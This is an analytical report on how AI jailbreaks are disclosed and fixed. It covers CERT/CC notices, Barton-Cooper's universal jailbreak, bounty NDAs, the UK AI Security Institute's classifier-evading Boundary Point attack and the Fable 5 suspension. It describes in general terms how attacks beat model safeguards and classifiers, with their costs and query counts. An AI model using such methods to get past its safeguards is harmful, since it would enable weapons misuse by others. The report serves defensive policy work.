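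An embargo would have achieved very little in the Ben-Gurion case because the idea was already public and the companies had had months to notice it. The researchers helped mainly by telling companies that an old public technique still worked, which the companies could have discovered by testing their models against published jailbreaks.

CERT/CC's trouble getting statements also seems to have had little to do with CERT/CC itself. Companies were slow to answer university researchers too, and OpenAI hadn't answered Kuszmar when he wrote on his own. Most developers in early 2025 didn't treat a jailbreak report as requiring a reply.

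### Kuszmar's account in 2026

More than a year later, Kuszmar (2026) told his own story in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that he had found several systemic flaws that affected nearly all major language models. He called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale safety research before people integrate these systems further into society.

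AInauten News (2026) reprints the essay's opening, set in the autumn of 2025. Kuszmar and a colleague, Matthew Gore-Kormanik, were playing the video game Fortnite when its Darth Vader character told them how to count cards and how to make napalm. This anecdote shows that a chatbot's weakness can appear in products built on its model. A player who wanted to report the problem would have to decide whether to tell Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, or the developer of the underlying model, and CERT/CC's notice doesn't list Epic Games.

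On 27 July 2026, about two weeks after the essay appeared, CERT/CC revised its January 2025 notice on ChatGPT, which now links to the essay. It last revised VU#667211 on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it. The sentence about companies altering their services is therefore unchanged, although the companies have since replaced their models several times.

Kuszmar now disputes that sentence as it applies to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology news site iGuRu.gr. The article reports that his July essay described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". He says that he tried Inception again a few days before the company's stock-market listing, that Claude was vulnerable to exactly the same prompts, and that Anthropic hasn't answered his messages about it. *Anthropic Accused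 of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the listing to 19 November 2026.

The evidence for this is thin. It is one researcher's word, and the iGuRu.gr article has the byline "newsbot". It isn't clear which Claude model he used, how many times he tried or how harmful the answers were. CERT/CC's notice contains no statement from Anthropic, so it has no record of the company calling anything resolved.

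But Kuszmar's claim is plausible. The Ben-Gurion researchers had already found that a technique could keep working for months after it became public. Anthropic could also check the claim easily, just by running the prompts he sent.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Kuszmar in public. Its nearest relevant comment came six months earlier, in The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), where spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary said in general terms that Claude has many layers of protection and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". If Anthropic applies the same reasoning to bug reports, it might call a jailbreak resolved once another layer, such as account monitoring, limits what an attacker can do with it, even though the person who reported it would see only that Claude still answered.

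### What "fixed" can mean

Kuszmar reportedly said that even the most basic blacklist would have stopped his prompts. A blacklist doesn't stop rephrased prompts, so a company might reasonably skip it and work on the general weakness instead. But telling a researcher that a jailbreak was resolved while his original prompts still worked would be much harder to defend.

When a company says it has fixed a jailbreak, it could mean several things. It may have blocked the exact prompts in the report, or made the technique fail even when someone rephrases them. It may have left the model unchanged and added a classifier that stops the worst answers. It may have fixed the chatbot on its website but not the version it sells to other businesses. All of these are useful, but the public can't judge the claim without knowing which one the company means.

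Testing a fix takes more than one attempt. Suppose a jailbreak used to work every time and now works on one attempt in ten. Someone who tries it once has a 90% chance of seeing it fail and concluding that the problem is gone. If they try it 30 times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is about 4%. Similarly, a single success in Kuszmar's test would show that the jailbreak can still work, but not how often.

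A fix may also disappear when a company releases a new model, because training starts largely afresh. Programmers have the same problem with fixed bugs that come back, so they keep a test for every bug and run all the tests on each new version. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks from outside researchers, says it similarly tests every model against every jailbreak that has worked before and counts how many still work.

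### Who should retest

The developers should do most of this work. They can test a model before anyone else has access to it, they know about every product that uses it, and they can rerun old prompts with very little effort. But their results won't give outsiders much assurance, because a company has an interest in closing reports and nobody else can see how it tested.

The person who found the jailbreak can check the company's fix and often wants to. Kuszmar did so without being asked. But finders have no duty to keep testing for years, they may not be able to afford hundreds of attempts on every new model, and some benefit from the publicity when a fix fails.

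A neutral coordinator is better placed to do it. CERT/CC already holds the reports, and in January 2025 it showed that it could test a jailbreak itself. It would need money and staff to do this regularly for eight products, especially if services such as FLARE-AI send it more reports.

CNAS, a think tank in Washington, proposes giving the job to the US government (CNAS, 2026). The National Security Agency and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards and testing, would set up a permanent process for new jailbreaks. They would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try them on models from across the industry and judge how severe the jailbreak is. Testing variants is the most valuable part, because it would show whether a company had done more than block a particular piece of text.

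The same process would also "authorize public disclosure", which is a serious drawback. If a government agency could delay publication indefinitely, companies would have less reason to hurry, and the agency might prefer to keep a useful jailbreak for itself.

CERT/CC or a similar body could retest the jailbreaks without that power. It could keep the prompts private, write new variants that the companies haven't seen, and run both on each major release. It could then publish the date, the model's name and how often each jailbreak worked. Attackers would learn almost nothing from this that they couldn't find out by trying a jailbreak themselves, and a company that had marked a report "resolved" would know that someone would check.

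## Independent researchers and the companies' own reporting channels

In September 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety training programme MATS, began telling companies about a jailbreak that was universal and model-agnostic. Unlike Kuszmar, who had turned to CERT/CC when he couldn't reach OpenAI, Barton-Cooper approached the companies directly. He found that some had no suitable channel for reporting it.

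Barton-Cooper later wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) with Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI. They argue that many companies have no official way to report a jailbreak, and that most of the others accept reports only from people who promise to stay silent.

### A jailbreak found by accident

In August 2025 Barton-Cooper was working on monitors that catch AI agents misbehaving covertly, and needed realistic examples of bad behaviour. He built a tool that got AI models to write them, and planned to publish its code. On 9 September he wondered whether someone could misuse the tool's central prompt.

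It took him two or three hours to turn that prompt into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. About three days later he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. The jailbreak combines several techniques that other people had already published.

If he had released the code as planned, anyone could have repeated those few hours of work. An embargo wouldn't have helped, because he wouldn't have known there was anything to report. He now recommends that before publishing a tool, researchers check how easily someone could turn it into an attack. This matters most for tools designed to make models misbehave, which safety researchers often need.

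### Whom he could reach

Barton-Cooper tried both official and informal channels. He and Gleave write that developers often provide no clear route to the right team, so they had to get attention through people they knew at the companies. Most researchers don't have such contacts. Even FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, finds that companies listen but dispute how severe a problem is and decide for themselves when to fix it.

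Barton-Cooper's worst experience was with xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The company excludes problems with models from its bug bounty and tells people to send them to a safety email address. In October 2025 he sent that address screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

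Someone at the company may have read the report despite the automated reply. The company's newer Grok models resist this jailbreak much better, and Barton-Cooper thinks the company may have fixed it on purpose. But he can't tell, which makes it harder to decide what is safe to publish. It would have been enough for the company to send two sentences confirming that the jailbreak worked and saying when it expected to have a fix.

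Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest some companies may have a reason not to answer reports. If a company acknowledges a report and somebody later uses the jailbreak to hurt people, the victims' lawyers could use the acknowledgement as evidence of negligence. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, although it later backed away from the bill. Companies clearly worry about lawsuits, but this isn't evidence that any of them ignored a report for that reason. A company with too few staff to answer its reports would look the same from outside.

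### What he published and what he kept back

In 2026 Barton-Cooper published his results without the jailbreak. He named the general kinds of technique it uses and reported how often it worked on 23 models from seven companies. On a set of 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, the nine most vulnerable models gave full answers 84% to 100% of the time, while three newer Claude models never gave one.

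He withheld the prompt, the details of how its parts fit together and the dangerous passages in the models' answers. Affected companies and government AI safety institutes can apply for a fuller version by giving their name, organisation and intended use. He also shared the prompt with the affected companies he managed to contact, and offered it to any others that got in touch.

He thought this much was safe to publish because every technique was already in the literature, and he wanted defenders and the public to know that the problem was still unsolved. He was less sure about giving results for individual models, since attackers could use them to find the easiest targets. Publishing them was probably right, because an attacker can find a weak model anyway by trying a few known jailbreaks, while a hospital or school choosing a chatbot is unlikely to do that.

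Withholding the prompt was also sensible, since using it would have taken no skill. But not long after Barton-Cooper wrote it, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator independently published a similar one that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A company that hears about a jailbreak privately can't count on many months before somebody else posts it.

### Which companies accept jailbreak reports

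In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Most of these routes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the finder promises to keep what they know secret.

| Company | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Who can use it | What the finder can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
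| OpenAI | Bounty for universal jailbreaks on biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000, with an NDA |
| Anthropic | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | Accepted applicants | A possible reward, but no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment and no NDA; can publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic |
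| Google DeepMind | None in its disclosure programme; feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | Any user | No guarantee of action |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | Nobody | Not applicable |
| SpaceXAI | None in its bounty; a safety email address | Anyone | An automated reply, in Barton-Cooper's case |

In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got the model to answer all of the programme's five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward, but still required an application and an NDA.

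Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe OpenAI's bounty as covering all four kinds of weapon, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only biology. Someone whose jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, like the ones Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, might not qualify. OpenAI has separate safety and security bounties for other problems.

Anthropic's disclosure rules vary widely by subject. Its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without consent. But in the policy for its main bug bounty, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose vulnerabilities publicly. Its newest channel, run through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, accepts cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone and explicitly allows finders to tell other affected companies.

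Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly had Fable 5 suspended over a jailbreak. The timing fits that explanation, but there is also a reasonable case for treating biology differently. A company that learns of a new hacking technique can patch its computers, while most people can do very little to protect themselves against a new biological weapon. This justifies more secrecy about the answers a jailbreak produces, but not about whether the company has dealt with the jailbreak.

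People outside the bounties can still email Anthropic. When it announced an invite-only jailbreak bounty in 2024, it also gave an address for reporting any other safety problem and asked for enough detail to reproduce it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore go slightly too far when they say there is no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak outside the bounties. But xAI had an email address too, and an address is only useful if the company tells people who reads it, when they will reply and what the finder may publish afterwards.

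### Why Google and others exclude jailbreaks

Google has given several reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. It told researchers that it prefers the reporting tools inside its products because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It also says in its policies that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation may be impossible.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. One is a thumbs-down button that lets users label an answer unsafe, but users get no acknowledgement and can't track the report. The other is a form for reporting content that breaks the law in the user's country. Neither lets researchers explain the method that produced the answer, which engineers would need to look for variants.

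The point about a user's own session makes sense for ordinary security, where the usual worry is that an attacker will get into somebody else's account. It makes much less sense when the user asks for help with a weapon, because the victims may never have used Google's chatbot. The lack of a complete fix may be a reason not to pay for every report, but Google could still make a technique less reliable if it knew about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

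Less powerful companies also exclude jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 96 had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI-specific problems. The policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times and accepted them in only 3 of those cases.

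Companies were much more willing to accept reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies the company's model. They accepted such reports in 9 of the 10 cases where their policies mentioned extraction, though these numbers are small. They were probably more willing because extraction threatens their own intellectual property and costs them money, while jailbreaks mostly endanger other people.

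Piao and colleagues put Google and Meta among the nine companies that most actively support reports of AI vulnerabilities. So both seem to have left jailbreaks out deliberately. They have considered which AI flaws to accept and decided that jailbreaks mostly don't belong in a security programme.

The study covers policies only up to August 2025, and companies change them often, with at least twenty making AI-related updates in 2024. The sample also includes many firms that build on other companies' models or sell tools for data scientists. Model developers did better than the rest, and only 8% of them had no reporting channel.

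The companies that most need jailbreak reports may lack a good way to receive them. FAR.AI tested four leading models and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's and SpaceXAI's, but none in OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Bounties may not explain the difference, since companies that spend heavily on safeguards are also more likely to pay people to test them.

### Why NDAs are worse when an attack works on many models

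Suppose a researcher finds a biology jailbreak that works on models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. She joins OpenAI's bounty program and signs an NDA that covers her prompts and findings. Telling Google about the jailbreak could then break the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the legal position is unclear, and a researcher who can't afford a lawyer will probably keep quiet.

If a researcher reports a model-agnostic attack to OpenAI under an NDA, OpenAI can protect its own users, but other affected companies don't know they have a problem. With an ordinary software flaw, the company that insists on secrecy is usually also the one that can fix it. With a model-agnostic attack, an NDA can prevent other companies that need to act from learning about the flaw.

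A researcher could try to warn the other companies before signing one company's NDA, but Google has no suitable form and SpaceXAI might not reply. If the jailbreak also works on Claude, she could report it through Anthropic's weapons bounty, but that has its own NDA, and each agreement could restrict what she tells the other company.

OpenAI could itself pass the report on to other companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind share such information. The arrangement is sensible, but outsiders don't know how much the companies use it. The researcher may never learn whether Google got the warning, and developers outside the forum would still need to hear about the jailbreak some other way.

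NDAs also make disputes about severity harder to settle. The company grades each submission, often by criteria that participants can't see, and has some interest in a low grade because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. If the company rates a jailbreak as minor, the finder may get no money and still have to stay silent, so nobody else can judge whether the grade was fair.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not get paid. Some Hacker News commenters reacted the same way to OpenAI's bounty. One said the work was well within their interests but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

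These comments don't show how many good researchers stay away. OpenAI may have doubled its reward because it wanted more applicants, or because its models had become harder to jailbreak.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to want some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the main one, that criminals could use a jailbreak if the finder publishes it before the company has responded. The model's answers can be dangerous too, because detailed instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous after the company has blocked the prompt that produced them.

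Companies also want to reuse the tests in their bounties. OpenAI measures every submission against the same set of questions, which would be less useful if participants published them. Keeping the programme small also has advantages. Anthropic (2025) said it made its jailbreak bounty invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback, which Barton-Cooper didn't get from xAI.

The companies' best argument for a long NDA is that jailbreaks are rarely fixed completely, so the full prompt may never become safe to publish.

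That is a good reason to keep prompts and dangerous answers private, perhaps permanently, but not to hide that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the company took to respond. It is an even worse reason to hide the prompt from other companies whose models have the same weakness. Each extra company could leak the prompt, but these companies already keep far more valuable secrets.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. Anthropic's cyber channel already allows most of this, so a company could adopt similar terms for reports about weapons without waiting for the clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want.

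The agreed period is essential because without it, researchers would have to wait for the company to declare a fix. Kuszmar's experience with Anthropic suggests that this could go badly.

### Safe harbour

Researchers who test for dangerous answers usually break the developer's usage policy, so they have good reason to want a safe harbour. Companies that have thought about AI flaws are more likely to offer one. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour wording in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

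Even a company with a safe harbour may not protect people who report jailbreaks. If the safe harbour covers only research within the scope of the company's reporting programme, and the programme excludes jailbreaks, the finder has no protection under it. They might reasonably decide it is safer to report nothing, or to post the jailbreak under a false name.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a company's safe harbour covers jailbreak testing. HackerOne's records have separate entries for a general safe harbour and an AI safe harbour. In its record for an older disclosure programme at Anthropic, the general safe harbour applies and the AI entry is blank. The blank may mean only that nobody filled it in, and Anthropic has since moved that programme into its main bounty. A company can easily remove the doubt by stating in writing that it won't ban or sue people who test for jailbreaks in good faith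 and report them privately. That promise should apply even if the company doesn't pay for jailbreak reports.

### Posting jailbreaks in public

Many jailbreakers ignore the official channels and post their findings on X. Pliny the Liberator, probably the best known of them, claimed in June 2026 to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic disputed the claim.

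Outsiders would struggle to settle a dispute like this from a few posted answers. Anthropic designed its system to switch from Fable 5 to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, when someone asked about a sensitive subject. A worrying answer might therefore have come from the weaker model. It might also have been no more useful than an internet search. To show that a jailbreak worked, the finder would need to establish which model answered and have an expert check the answer.

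Public posting has three advantages for a model-agnostic attack, and no private channel in the table offers all three. It reaches every developer on the same day, including small ones that have no reporting channel. The finder doesn't have to sign anything, and customers can see that a company's safeguards have failed.

Posting a jailbreak publicly also reaches everyone who wants to misuse the models. Even if the companies block the prompt within about a week, as they seem to have done in 2023, criminals can do a lot with it in that time. The risk may be acceptable if the jailbreak only makes a chatbot swear. If it produces useful instructions for a weapon, the finder should give the companies at least a week's notice before posting it, even if some of them never reply.

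In July 2026 Pliny instead announced that he was withholding a technique that he said worked on all models. An announcement like this helps attackers very little, but the public has very little reason to believe it. Someone in his position could let a neutral tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, try the technique on current models and publish only the success rates.

Withholding a technique from the public also doesn't protect anyone unless the companies learn enough to defend against it. If the technique worked on every model, Pliny would have to report it under OpenAI's NDA, through Google's thumbs-down button and to SpaceXAI's inbox, and find a way to reach all the developers that have no reporting channel.

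## The 2026 UK government attack published without its code

Davies and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also find attacks that affect several companies, but they have much less trouble getting an answer than Kuszmar or Barton-Cooper did. The institute's September 2025 blog post, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, describes its voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. Davies said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that when his team reports a problem, the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us".

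In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which reported that an automated program had found universal jailbreaks that got past the classifiers Anthropic and OpenAI used against biological misuse.

Like the 2023 attack, this one ran automatically, worked on more than one company's products and had no complete fix. The 2023 researchers released their code, but the institute didn't.

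### What the institute released, and when

The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. That is close to the 45 days CERT/CC normally allows, and much longer than the few days' notice given in 2023. Both companies reproduced the attack with the institute's help and built defences against it. The institute published while they were still working on those defences.

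A company privately told about an attack can do much more than block a prompt. CyberScoop reported that after government testers found an earlier jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system instead of trying to patch that jailbreak.

The institute then published a blog post and a paper explaining how the attack works, how often it succeeded, what it cost and how defenders should respond. It withheld all the code, some details of the algorithm, and the strings that beat the two companies' classifiers. The paper does include one example string, but the researchers made it against a simple test classifier, not either company's product.

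*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* is on the programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, even though it was published without its code.

### Why the institute published any of it

In the paper's impact statement, the researchers argue that publication does more good than harm. They say the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers, so no company can simply patch it, and everyone who relies on classifiers should know about it. They also think the main idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring something similar. They want defenders to know that checking each request separately isn't enough.

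The claim about sophisticated attackers resembles the one Zou and colleagues made in 2023, and it is just as hard to test. The AI Security Institute says the attack took months of research. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that it was the first automated attack of its kind they knew of. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier attempts, people had fully succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers only once. This suggests that the attack was hard to find, but a criminal who had found it would have had good reason to keep it secret.

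The argument about defence is more convincing. The program needed about 660,000 requests to beat Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 to beat OpenAI's, and it set off many alarms in the process. A system that checks one request at a time can miss a pattern that is obvious across all of them, so the institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

The companies had exempted the institute's accounts from bans. The institute acknowledges that they would probably have banned an ordinary account for setting off so many alarms. The attack would therefore be harder for a criminal than the results alone suggest.

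Describing the attack was useful, even though the institute could have given this advice without doing so. Monitoring costs money, and companies are more likely to pay for it after seeing that an attack has beaten two of the best classifiers. Defenders also learn from the description roughly what pattern to look for.

### What the withheld parts protect

Running the program cost about $330 against Anthropic's classifier and $210 against OpenAI's. Most criminals could afford that, so the main obstacle is knowing how to build the program.

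The institute has some evidence of how large that obstacle is. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The team also watched experienced engineers try to build the attack from the public paper, and concluded that the engineers would need to do substantial further research. These checks are useful because most researchers who withhold something only assume that it will slow attackers down.

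The delay of several weeks may shrink, because AI agents are getting better at this kind of work. The agents in *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt 30 published jailbreaks in an average of 28 minutes each, including eight for which they had only the text of the paper. They also rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code. Having the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The gain was about five percentage points for the two simplest attacks, but almost 49 points for one complicated attack.

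Five attacks is a small sample, but the result makes sense. Withholding the code for a simple jailbreak protects very little if the paper explains everything else, but the code for a complicated one contains many small decisions that the paper leaves out. The institute's attack is complicated, and the institute also withheld part of the algorithm. That probably protects more than withholding the code, because someone who had the full algorithm could get an agent to write the code.

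The strings take no skill to use, so withholding them mainly hinders the least able attackers.

### What withholding costs other scientists

Withholding the strings does very little harm to science. A string that worked on a company's classifier in November 2025, when the researchers ran their tests, may fail on the current version. If it failed for another laboratory today, that laboratory couldn't tell whether the original claim was wrong or the company had fixed the problem.

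Withholding the code and the algorithmic details has bigger drawbacks. A university team that wanted to test whether its new classifier resists this attack would first have to spend weeks rebuilding the attack. If the rebuilt version failed, the team couldn't tell whether the classifier was good or they had guessed a missing detail wrong. Researchers also can't use the institute's program as a shared standard test, as they can with the 2023 program.

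The institute could lessen this drawback by running its program on other researchers' classifiers and sending them the scores. This would take staff time, but it would give the researchers a useful test and keep the code private.

Outsiders also have to take more on trust. As with the jailbreaks in CERT/CC's notice, the public can't check how well the new defences work. There is good evidence that the attack itself worked, because both companies confirmed it despite having an interest in disputing it. Anthropic also agreed that the result would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

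### Developers who got no warning

The AI Security Institute gave advance notice to the companies whose systems it had tested. Other developers learned about the attack from the publication, at the same time as any criminals who read it. In May 2026, about three months too late to help with this attack, the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

These developers could still act straight away by counting how often each account sets off a classifier, then slowing down or banning the accounts that do so most. They could also stop relying on a classifier as their only protection. But they couldn't easily test their own systems against the attack, and the institute's post doesn't offer them a way to apply for the missing details, although Barton-Cooper offered one for his jailbreak.

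The full version of the institute's advice is harder to follow. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is mainly about stopping rivals from copying a model by training on its answers, recommends the same kind of monitoring. But it warns that current monitoring probably detects attacks only afterwards, and that attackers reportedly spread their requests across many accounts in different places. A small company may not have the security team that a large one can assign to this problem. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor requests when people run the model on their own computers.

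The lack of warning probably did limited damage. The institute says getting past a model's own training is much easier than getting past a strong classifier, so developers without strong classifiers were already easier targets. A warning would mainly have helped the few other companies with comparable defences. The institute could, with very little risk, have sent them a general warning and its advice on monitoring six weeks early, without the code or strings.

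### How other researchers have divided their material

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues faced a similar choice with the jailbreak in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), which worked on models from several developers. They told the developers first and described the attack in general terms, but withheld the prompts and details of how they had made them. They wanted other researchers to know what kind of weakness existed without making the attack easy to copy.

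They also estimated that writing a successful prompt by hand would take one to four hours. So withholding their prompts might delay a capable attacker by an afternoon, compared with several weeks for the institute's attack. It would still stop people unwilling to spend an afternoon on it.

The general description of the UK government attack was enough to spread the idea. *ADVERSA*, from March 2026, cites the UK paper as evidence that its techniques were already in the literature. For that reason, its author didn't tell Anthropic, Google or OpenAI about the jailbreaks before publication. The author released the testing framework, withheld the successful prompts and two of the five harmful requests, and offered the full material to researchers who asked.

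These decisions are somewhat inconsistent. The author withheld the prompts because their exact wording could help attackers, but that was also a reason to send them to the three companies, which could have tested them in a few minutes. The Ben-Gurion researchers found that a company can stay vulnerable to a technique long after it becomes public.

The evidence in *ADVERSA* is also very limited. *ADVERSA* reports four jailbreaks in 15 conversations, with only one conversation for each combination of model and request. It acknowledges this limitation and calls for larger studies. Other researchers can use the framework to run these, but they can't repeat the four jailbreaks without asking for the prompts.

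*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a more formal system with two sets of material. The public set contains the test procedure, scoring rules, summary results and prompts with the sensitive parts removed. The restricted set contains the full transcripts and shows which provider's model produced each one. Affected providers can see it to fix problems and test the fixes, and peer reviewers can see it in confidence. This is clearer than an offer to share material "on request", but independent researchers who want to repeat the work have no automatic right to the restricted set.

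*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) includes prompt templates with only the harmful examples removed. The researchers gave OpenAI the complete versions before publication. They argue that concealing the method would bring "limited security benefit", while publishing it would help people build defences. That argument is reasonable for a technique simple enough for attackers to work out themselves, but much less so for one that takes an expert weeks to rebuild.

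The JailbreakBench repository is at the open end of disclosure practice. According to the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, it stores jailbreak prompts, the models' responses and the settings that produced them, and its founders want other researchers to add more. The field has generally been hesitant to share such material, according to the thesis.

The table arranges these practices by how much becomes public, starting with the least.

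| What becomes public | What an attacker still has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The finding, with success rates and broad types of attack | Choose a technique and make it work | Maple and colleagues |
| A general description of the method | Spend hours writing a simple prompt, or weeks building a complicated program | Shah and colleagues; AI Security Institute |
| Prompts with the harmful parts removed | Fill in the gaps | *Unvalidated Trust*; *Involuntary In-Context Learning* |
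| The full method and code | Run the program | The 2023 automated attack |
| Working prompts | Copy and paste | The JailbreakBench repository |

Describing a hand-written jailbreak, like the two in CERT/CC's notice, reveals most of the attack. With an automated attack, most of the difficulty is in turning a general description into a working program, and the institute did not publish its program.

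Whether to publish the models' answers needs a separate decision, since the answers can be dangerous on their own. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* cut each sample answer to two or three steps and paraphrased the one about weapons. Shah and colleagues removed chemical names from an answer about making drugs. Readers can still see that the model complied and have what they need to judge the attack.

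Researchers can also stage a release by date. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to release the testing software and method first, and to withhold the full set of attacks until the archival version of the paper is public. This tells other scientists when to expect the attacks, but the date depends on when the paper comes out, not on whether anyone has built a defence.

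### Checking work that stays private

Researchers can withhold material from the public and still let somebody check it. *ExploitBench* (2026), a test of AI agents' hacking skills, reproduces the rules of a venue that requires an "Open Science" appendix. Under these rules, researchers must list everything needed to evaluate the work, explain how reviewers can get it, and justify anything they can't share. The rules also encourage redacted or artificial versions when the real material is too dangerous to share.

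*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) recommends that researchers normally tell affected vendors early enough for them to fix the problem before publication, and explain why if they don't. *ADVERSA* gives an explanation, so a rule like this works only if reviewers are willing to reject poor explanations.

Peer review doesn't seem to require researchers to release everything. *Recognition Without Mitigation* surveyed papers on AI hacking agents and found that 40% of the peer-reviewed papers released code or prompts, compared with 68% of the others.

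Reviewers usually see the material only once, and readers may have questions years later. The restricted set described in *Unvalidated Trust* partly addresses this with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a fingerprint of the files and changes if even one character changes. An auditor who later receives the files can use it to check that nobody has altered them. The commitment can't show that the experiments were honest, but it stops researchers from secretly improving their evidence after a dispute begins.

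The paper offers the fingerprint to reviewers and affected providers. Researchers could safely publish one, since nobody can use it to reconstruct the files.

Maple and colleagues give trusted reviewers fuller access to their October 2026 benchmark, covering the attacks, the models' answers and the scoring records. So far, one organisation that belongs to MLCommons, the industry group behind the benchmark, has reviewed the attack programs. That is better than no review, but a reviewer from outside the group would be more convincing.

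The researchers gave developers 14 days' notice. They treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm it could do. They expect never to publish results on weapons capable of mass harm in more detail than an average across all the models.

Withholding more information wasn't always safer. Child-safety experts told Maple and colleagues that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. The researchers plan to publish these results once they can report margins of error. For now, they withhold each model's results on individual subjects, partly because their automated scoring still makes too many mistakes.

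They also had a scientific reason to hide the attacks. If developers know which jailbreaks a benchmark contains, they can train their models to resist those, and the models will score well without being any safer in general. Keeping the code private also protects the institute's attack from this kind of training, but the public will benefit only if somebody keeps running the attack on new models and publishes the scores.

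## The 2026 Fable 5 suspension and the first severity scale

In June 2026, an unpublished jailbreak report led the US government to impose export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took both offline for all users.

Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak, which concerned only one company's model, Fable 5. Anthropic and the government both knew roughly what the jailbreak did and still couldn't agree on whether it was serious. If an attack worked on many models, several companies, and perhaps several governments, would face the same question at the same time.

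### From release to suspension in three days

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
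|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the US government about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

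Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

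Amazon's researchers seem to have tested Fable 5 after its release, so Anthropic probably had their report for at most two days before the government heard about it. By CISA's standard, that is barely enough time to acknowledge a report.

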